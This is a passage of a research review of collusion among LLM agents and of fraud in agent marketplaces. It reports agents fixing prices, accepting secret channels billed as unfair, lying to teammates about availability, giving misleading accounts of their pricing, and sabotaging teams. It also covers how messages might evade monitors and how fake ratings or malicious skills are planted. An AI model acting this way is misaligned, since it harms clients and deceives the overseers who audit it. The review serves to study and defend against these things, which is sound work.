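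One of the tested models, o3, also read the logs and scored how illegal the behaviour looked. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The post doesn't state how many games were run, so the percentages aren't enough to rank the models. If each model had played 20 games, the gap between Grok 4 and o3 (51%) would be about five games.

Some of the high scores look too harsh. In games where sellers couldn't message one another, Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask 40 against a bid of 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10. The deal may have shut out other traders, but it isn't a bidding ring, and a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is normally just bargaining.

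The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour indirectly. It described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and risk checks as another system's job, so an agent could easily conclude that legality wasn't its concern. Still, the quoted messages show sellers proposing price floors to one another without being asked. The post doesn't give average prices for games with and without the chat, so we can't tell how much those floors raised prices.

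### Ability and inclination

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a resource. In the two-agent version, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, and an agent's share equals its share of the total bids. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and makes a profit of 0.5, and neither can do better by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but each agent's profit rises to 0.9 and the resource's owner receives 0.2 instead of 1.

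An agent can earn more in the short run by cheating on this arrangement. If one agent bids 0.1, the other can bid about 0.35 and make a profit of 1.21. Yet over ten rounds, agents running on Gemini Pro lowered their bids together and ended near the best joint result.

The agents' prompt had explained how to collude. It included the fact that lowering bids by the same factor would save both sides money, along with instructions to signal cooperation with a very low bid, match a low bid from the opponent, and punish a high one. The result is therefore evidence that the agents can collude, but it doesn't show that they are inclined to. When Yao and colleagues asked agents to maximise only the current round's profit, the agents settled on competitive bids. When agents were asked to maximise total profit over many rounds but given no hints, they changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended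 on where they started.

The ability still matters, because a dishonest owner could write such a prompt in a few lines. An owner may not need to ask for collusion at all. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with automatically optimised prompts kept prices steadier and got closer to monopoly profits than agents with ordinary prompts. They also did this in markets they hadn't practised in. The optimised prompts included advice to keep stable discounts relative to rivals and avoid ties.

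*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests more directly whether agents are inclined to collude, by offering them an advantage they could refuse. The agents played a bluffing card game or competed for apples in a shared orchard. One agent could choose a partner and get either a secret message channel or secret advice on helping that partner. The agent was told that this would be unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time.

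Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when the offer mentioned unfairness. When it didn't, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. These acceptances are less troubling than accepting an offer that mentions unfairness, because an agent may see nothing wrong with a private channel offered in neutral terms. But anyone recruiting a contractor into a collusion ring can choose the neutral wording.

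Many proposed alliances failed because the chosen partner refused to join. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel but usually chose Claude as its partner. Claude refused, so only 30% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working channel. A collusion ring that recruits agents running on different models could have the same problem, at least until its members learn which agents to ask.

### High prices without messages

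In theory, sellers who deal with each other repeatedly can collude without exchanging messages. An early experiment with LLMs, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much of each good to sell and the total supply sets the price. According to a summary by Agrawal and colleagues, the agents divided the market by specialising in different goods, which raised prices by 25%. Contractors could divide subtasks in the same way, with one taking legal work and another taking programming. Specialising is harmless if each contractor is better at its own kind of work, but it costs clients money if a capable rival stays away to avoid a price war.

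In most later research, agents set prices directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt substantially affected how high prices rose.

Most such studies give every seller the same model and the same information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and couldn't communicate. Their prompts told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

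| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| Two LLMs, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient LLM and a program that learns by trial and error | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

The results mostly fit the theory of repeated dealing. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices has trouble detecting a cheat. The effect with five sellers is within the error of up to 5% that Keppo and colleagues found when they checked their agents against known solutions. Under the simple theory, five very patient sellers could collude, so the agents' failure to do so probably reflects how hard it is for a larger group to settle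 on a price without talking.

Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than two did, although they took longer. Part of the difference may be that a third seller lowers the competitive price, which was the baseline for measuring the increase. Inviting a third bidder therefore may not stop sellers from colluding.

Using models of different sizes didn't protect buyers either. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which made their prices steadier. A client that wants variety would do better to mix bidders with different goals or methods, but it usually can't see what those are.

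Pricing software that doesn't use LLMs may already have had this effect in a real market. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms. Margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no way to communicate with one another. Keppo and colleagues add that the same research found higher margins only where all local competitors had adopted such software.

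### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

An agent may charge high prices because it misjudges the market, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that researchers need to test whether the agents would retaliate strongly enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Earlier LLM studies inferred the threat of retaliation from past prices, from what the agents wrote, or from restarting the agents with a planted plan.

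Keppo and colleagues measure only whether prices settle above the competitive level, since high prices harm buyers whatever caused them. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but a client choosing a remedy also needs to know the cause. If contractors charge too much because they misread demand, publishing past prices could help them correct the mistake, but if they are colluding, it would help the cartel.

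Yao and colleagues forced one agent to cheat in a game where two firms choose quantities. Each firm had been producing 3.75 units. When the experimenters raised the first firm's output to 5.625, the second raised its own to 5.0. After the first firm cut its output to 2.5, the second returned to 3.75. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but the agents may have been instructed to punish. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print, which is for the bidding game, includes that instruction.

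Cooperation in these games broke down towards the announced last round and when one agent valued the market much more than the other. In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they saw everyone's individual moves but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. A marketplace could similarly try to disrupt collusion by publishing average prices instead of individual bids, although with only two contractors, each could still work out the other's bid.

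### Private channels inside a team

Agents that are supposed to work together can also form a coalition against the rest of the team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in tasks such as sharing out software jobs. Each agent has its own skills and available hours, which the others don't know. The agents discuss the jobs, then each picks one. The team scores points for completing important jobs efficiently and loses points if two agents choose the same one. In the main experiment, the researchers also gave two agents a private channel.

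Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by the damage to the team's score $F$. A coalition is collusive to degree $\Delta$ if

$$F(x^*) - F(x) \geq \Delta$$

where $x$ is the set of choices that results from the coalition's behaviour and $x^*$ is the best set for the team. The best set is hard to find in practice, so they compare the result with what the same team achieves without a private channel.

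A separate measure, the coalition's advantage, tracks the coalition's own gain. An agent's regret is how many points it fell short of the best it could have done, given what everyone else chose. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two colluding agents each fall 1 point short and the other four fall 4 points short on average, the coalition's advantage is 3 points. Neither measure proves intent, since agents can also lower the team's score by planning badly.

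The headline result is that 11 of 19 models gained some advantage when two agents received a private channel and no instruction to collude. This means very little, because about half of the models would show a gain by chance. The paper's appendix compares matched runs with and without the channel:

| Effect of the private channel, averaged over 19 models | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score for the messages, on a scale from 0 to 5 | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
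| Coalition's advantage, in points | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The channel therefore changed what agents wrote, but there is no clear evidence that it changed their actions. Nakamura and colleagues call the gap between plans and actions "collusion on paper". Even agents told to maximise the coalition's points sometimes failed to carry out their plan. Two colluding Kimi-K2 agents did hardly any better when they chose first, although better jobs were still available.

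The evidence from the messages is also weaker than it sounds. On the judge's main scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal teamwork. In one of the paper's examples of uninstructed collusion, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and advises its partner to take a cheaper one so that they don't duplicate work. A private channel also gives the judge more messages between the two agents that could look suspicious. The judge was GPT-5.4, and its rankings of transcripts agreed only moderately with those of human readers on two of the three questions it answered.

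GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite gap. In 50 matched runs, the channel raised its coalition's advantage by 2.18 points but raised the score for its messages by only 0.13. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is exploratory. It still suggests that an auditor who relies on incriminating messages could miss agents that take the best jobs without sending any.

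### What an auditor can learn from messages

An auditor who reads only messages may therefore accuse agents that did no harm and miss some that did. The agents' private reasoning isn't a reliable substitute. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared how nine models explained their prices with how they set them. The most collusive model was open about its aim of cooperating but gave a misleading account of what drove its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately still charged more than the competitive price.

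Messages between agents can still give investigators a reason to look further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* regards open agreements as the easiest kind of collusion to detect, but warns developers against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, because this could push them towards collusion it can't detect. Agents could also hide signals in innocent-looking wording or in the size and timing of their bids.

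Questioning agents directly may help auditors detect collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes an exploratory test in which GPT-6-Luna agents judged a partner's work. Agents that had been rewarded for colluding accepted the work without seeing the complete log in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history. But they then told the auditor that the log hadn't arrived, and none covered for its partner. Other models may not disclose this as readily.

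The auditor should also compare contractors' bids with one another, because each contractor's bids can look normal on their own. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) explains this for two firms whose bidding agents run on the same model. To apply the explanation to contractors, suppose that two contractors each bid \$40 half the time and \$60 the other half, and the client pays the lower bid. If they bid independently, at least one bids \$40 three-quarters of the time, and the client pays \$45 on average. If they always make the same bid, the client pays \$50 on average, even though each contractor's own record looks the same as when they bid independently.

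Matching bids don't prove an agreement either. Both contractors' costs may have risen together, or, as in Diagon, copies of one model may reason alike. An auditor can adjust for shared costs and check how closely the remaining differences in the bids match. That would show the harm to the client but not whether anyone intended it.

### Remedies with test results

Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private channel and posted any secret job-sharing deals on the team's public board. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and were instructed to collude. Over 40 matched runs, the monitor cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 points. The 95% range for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06 points, so the monitor probably works, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

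This remedy needs access to the private messages. A company can monitor agents on its own systems, but a client can't read what two outside contractors send each other over their own connection. A marketplace could require contractors to use its channel, but it couldn't stop their owners from setting up another.

In the *Sticky Collusion* test, closing the channel between the agents cut the number of accepted verdicts from 50 of 60 to 4 of 60. This measure works only if the agents have no other way to communicate, and it would also prevent honest contractors from coordinating on a shared job.

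Nakamura and colleagues also tested a defence against false claims. Colluding agents told others that a colleague was unavailable all week, and the others believed this in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent could see a tamper-proof record of the colleague's real availability, the number fell to zero. A marketplace could protect contractors in the same way by publishing verified delivery records. But a record wouldn't have stopped the liars in Ng and Shen's goods market, because nobody could check their most effective claims.

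Monitoring may be most valuable for agents with unusual control over the others. In a simulated hospital, coalitions achieved their goals more reliably if they included the agent that distributed supplies. When told to sabotage the team, coalitions with this agent raised the team's loss to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for coalitions of ordinary departments. The equivalent in a subtask market would be an agent that decides who gets which job.

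Owners could also tell their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. This could prevent honest owners' agents from colluding accidentally, but a dishonest owner would leave the instruction out.

### Goods, team tasks and paid subtasks

None of these experiments tests collusion among contractors that bid for a client's subtasks:

| Experiment | Told to collude? | Messages | Models | Rounds | What the agents did |
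|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | No | With and without | Same and mixed | 30 | Traded metal |
| LessWrong post | No | Yes | Several | 8 | Traded assets |
| Yao and colleagues, bidding game | Yes | No | Same | 10 | Bid for a shared resource |
| Keppo and colleagues | No | No | Same and mixed | Many | Set prices for goods |
| Nakamura and colleagues | With and without | Yes | Mostly same | One choice after discussion | Shared out unpaid jobs |

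Researchers have run experiments with LLM agents that sell goods, varying whether the sellers can message each other, whether they use the same model, and whether the time horizon is short or long. In teams that divide up jobs, they have compared collusion that agents were instructed to attempt with collusion that arose spontaneously, but those jobs had no prices. Diagon had contractors from several model families bid repeatedly for real subtasks, but it wasn't designed to detect collusion.

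*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* also comes close, since its agents bid for steps in a larger job. In one test, an agent with no rival for a step cut its bid almost to the minimum, which left little money for the agent before it. Adding rivals with similar costs solved the problem. The low bid came from a lack of competition, but an auditor who looked only at prices could mistake it for collusion.

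Collusion could be harder or easier in a market for subtasks than in a market for metal. Jobs differ, so a ring member may not be able to tell whether a partner's low bid is a betrayal or an honest estimate for an easy job. A partner can also undercut the ring by offering better work at the agreed price. But the winner can pay a losing partner through a subcontract, which the sellers in these experiments couldn't do.

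A direct test could use a market like Diagon and change one condition at a time. The prompt from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of four sellers run by different models, would suit this test because it sets long-run profit as the goal without mentioning undercutting or coordination. The test should also compare first-price and second-price rules, since in theory a ring is easier to break under first-price rules. The experiments in the table used midpoint prices, posted prices or shares of a resource, so they can't show whether this difference affects LLM contractors.

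## What operating agent markets show so far

Agents can already hire one another for real money, in markets that differ mainly in who vouches for the contractor and who decides whether it gets paid.

### Three markets and their rules

OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace called OKX AI in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes the company's announcement. Developers list agents with their services and prices. Agents post tasks, pick a contractor and pay only once they have the result. The client pays per call for standard services. For complex work, it pays into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the contractor delivers. Each agent keeps one identity and builds up its reputation across both kinds of work.

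These are the company's claims, and some details are unclear. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, which introduces the company's payment protocol, marks escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon", while the launch announcement presents escrow as a way to pay. According to the rules of a contest on HackQuest, a site for developers, OKX reviews services before listing them, but it's unclear how strict the review is. Before the launch, OKX ran a closed test with 50 service providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. That figure counts sellers, so it is weak evidence of how much work anybody bought.

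Agentalent.ai, which the software company monday.com launched in March 2026, works more like a recruitment agency. Companies use it to hire an agent for a defined role. According to the press release, *monday.com Launches Agentalent.ai, a Hiring Platform for Enterprise AI Agents*, every agent first goes through authentication, authorisation and qualification. Lagonsin (2026), in *monday.com launches AI agent hiring platform Agentalent.ai*, adds that the process includes real-world tasks and examines how agents handle ambiguity. Such tests could supply the evidence of skill that an Agent Card lacks. Their value is uncertain because it is unclear how many agents fail and whether monday.com repeats the tests after a developer swaps the model.

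The Agent Commerce Protocol, from a project called Virtuals, comes closest to the trade in subtasks described so far. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain how a job runs:

1. The client opens a job that names the contractor, an expiry date and, optionally, an evaluator.
2. The client's payment goes into an escrow contract that all jobs share.
3. The contractor does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
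4. If the job succeeds, the contract pays the contractor, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or expires, it refunds the client.

Escrow assures the contractor that the money exists, but a client can still reject good work and a contractor can still bribe the evaluator.

### A public standard for identity and ratings

OKX and monday.com each control who enters their market, whereas *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for markets with no such gatekeeper. Its first draft appeared in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it, which can point to its Agent Card. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and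 colleagues found no working version of it on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026.

The rule on who may rate an agent has changed. In the first draft, a contractor had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement but acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible, since a contractor can authorise fake accounts of its own. A contractor could also refuse to authorise clients that seemed likely to complain. The smart contracts now in use drop the requirement and let anyone rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. An owner can get round this restriction by using another wallet.

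The standard also can't guarantee that an agent has the skills it advertises. It leaves that to the ratings and the independent checks.

### Many registered agents, few at work

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating from the launch to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three most active blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
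| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Accounts that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The percentages imply that roughly 12,000 of 173,000 registered agents offered a service in the required format, though not that anyone bought one. Base had 28,592 rated agents but fewer than 8,000 with a valid file declaring a service, so more than 70% of the rated agents had no such file when the study ended. Some of these agents may have taken a service down or used the wrong format, but it seems unlikely that most of their ratings came from satisfied customers.

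Ownership also looks concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Part of this concentration is harmless, because some platforms register agents in bulk and then pass them on. One account on Base received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, examined about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. About 95% had no recorded client, meaning no account had left them feedback in the registry, and agents rarely rated other agents. An agent that worked without getting a rating would therefore look idle. One reply to the post pointed out that agents may also deal with each other without recording it on the blockchain.

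### Payments that go round in circles

Payments should be better evidence than registrations. x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request with a digital dollar, and its supporters cite its hundreds of millions of payments as proof that an agent economy exists. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced x402 payments on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 and counted 136.7 million, worth \$44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

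They then checked whether the money ever left the payer's group of linked wallets. They linked wallets mainly when the same source had funded them.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that wasn't fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet with no known link | 15.0% | 29.1% |

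Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in one campaign in November 2025. In another case, one source gave 337 wallets \$40 or \$50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the source.

Faking payments costs the payer almost nothing, because the companies that relay x402 payments also cover the blockchain fees. Those fees came to about \$356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. Anyone who benefits from appearing busy can therefore make millions of payments by reusing the same small sum.

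The linked wallets in the middle row needn't have one owner, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues can therefore only put the value of independent trade between \$188,000 and \$20.3 million. The lower figure, about \$670 a day, is what sellers in the protocol's public catalogue received from wallets with no known link to them. The upper figure is everything the researchers couldn't show to be fictitious, and it overstates the trade in subtasks because x402 also pays for data and computing.

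The catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base but only 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned \$10 or more. Money flowed almost entirely from payers to a few large recipients, and hardly any agents both bought and sold.

### Who writes the ratings

The ratings on ERC-8004 are no more reliable than the payment counts. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings cite neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. Nothing on record shows that the rest were customers, though they may have paid in some other way.

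Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probable Sybil identities if their wallets got their first money from the same source. The flagged reviewers made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing their ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings.

These figures probably overestimate fraud. Ling and colleagues' warning applies here too, because a common source of money doesn't prove a common owner. However, the largest linked groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop could be due to sabotage or to a program that gives every agent about 70.

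A false rating is cheap. Suppose a client hires only agents that average at least $\tau$ out of 100. An agent with $n$ ratings that average $m$ needs

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

extra perfect ratings to qualify, where the brackets mean rounding up. With four ratings averaging 80 and a threshold of 90, it needs four more, which cost about one cent on Base. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined needed only one. In practice a single rating can do far more damage than this, because the contracts accept scores far outside the range from 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

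Clients can ignore impossible scores and use the median instead of the average, but five false ratings still control the median if only four are honest. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment. The x402 data suggest that this wouldn't be enough by itself, since a contractor can pay itself through a second wallet. If the marketplace kept a 5% fee on every job, a false review of a \$10 job would cost 50 cents instead of a fraction of a cent.

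So far there is little money to steal. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received \$0.70. But *AgentValve* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 puts no limit on how much a client can lose by trusting a score. If a client's owner lets it send \$10,000 to any agent rated above 90, a rating that costs a fraction of a cent could put all of it at risk.

### Malicious listings in a skill marketplace

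The clearest confirmed attacks come from a related kind of market, ClawHub, which distributes skills (packages of instructions and code) for the personal AI agent OpenClaw. An installed skill runs with the agent's access to files and passwords, so a malicious skill can do much more harm than a bad summary.

In early 2026, attackers used ClawHub to distribute skills that stole passwords, cryptocurrency and access keys. One posed as a weather assistant. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings to push their own above the genuine ones. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill.

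Estimates of how common malicious skills were vary with who counted and when. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a first audit by the security company Koi, which found 341 among 2,857 skills (12%), and a later scan by Bitdefender, which found at least 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8%). *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800, or roughly 20% of the registry, which would imply a registry of only about 4,000 skills. It also describes a broader study of 98,380 skills from public registries, which confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 (0.16%). Security companies' scans may count anything suspicious, while a study that confirms each case will miss some. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names, which further complicates the totals.

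According to *ASTELD*, ordinary virus scanners can't reliably catch malicious skills, because a skill can contain harmful instructions in plain English and no harmful code. But *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they came from a few large campaigns, which mostly used familiar tricks from attacks on software libraries rather than this newer method.

These cases show that attackers will exploit cheap accounts and fake popularity when the reward is large enough. Stolen passwords are worth far more than the few dollars that most x402 sellers have earned. The cases aren't direct evidence about subtask markets, because nobody in them hired a contractor.

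### What outsiders can't see

None of these studies reports contractor agents colluding on price. The groups of linked reviewers come closest, but they manipulated ratings rather than bids, and many of the groups may each be a single party with several wallets.

This is weak evidence that contractors don't collude, because researchers see only part of the market. A public blockchain shows which wallet paid which, how much and when, as well as registrations and ratings. It doesn't show who owns a wallet, what agents said to each other in private, which bids lost or how good the work was. Even in the Agent Commerce Protocol, where refunds are visible, an outsider can't tell whether the contractor failed or the client lied. Company-run marketplaces may reveal less. One entrant in the OKX contest claims on HackQuest that its service reads ratings, sales and reviews from OKX's own records. That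 would help researchers if it works, but they still wouldn't see private messages.

The existing methods also mostly catch careless cheats. They won't link an owner's wallets if the owner funds each one from a different source. To detect a bidding ring, an investigator needs the losing bids and some idea of what the work cost, and x402 payments record neither.

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a ring is operating somewhere, and that studies like these would expose one in ten such rings. After they find nothing, your estimate should fall only to about 28%.

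Sellers may also have little reason to collude yet. Ling and colleagues compared the customers of the 40 largest x402 recipients and found that a typical pair had none in common. Sellers that don't compete for the same clients gain nothing by agreeing not to undercut each other. We can therefore infer little from the lack of reported collusion rings about what would happen in a busier market.

### Who answers in law

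A court can't fine an agent, so responsibility generally falls on the people and companies behind it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously.

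A company whose agent misdescribes its services may be liable even if nobody there wrote the false claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without proving that the seller meant to deceive. This matters because LLM contractors often overestimate their abilities. But a client that loses a dollar to an anonymous wallet is unlikely to sue.

If two owners agree that their agents will keep bids high, they have formed an ordinary cartel, and using software doesn't excuse them. But US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". European Union law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it lets companies adapt independently to what their rivals do. Agents that settle on high prices just by watching each other, as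 some did in the laboratory, may not be breaking any law, even though the client pays as much as it would to a cartel.

Lawmakers can't easily ban high prices that move together, because honest sellers also watch their rivals and a court would have to tell each seller what it should have charged. If the agents agree on a price in messages their owners never saw, it is less clear whether the owners have made an agreement.

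Recent measures target shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It covers software that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, that would stop the software from using rivals' confidential data to make those recommendations.

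It is unclear how these rules apply to contractors that happen to run the same LLM. If each contractor's agent sees only that contractor's costs and the published winning bids, the contractors share a model but no confidential data, and they may never have agreed to anything. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if they had all hired one company to prepare their bids.

Sybil identities also fall outside the usual cartel rules, because a single owner with five accounts has no rival to conspire with. A client would normally have to accuse the owner of fraud or deception instead, and would first have to prove that the same owner controls all the accounts.
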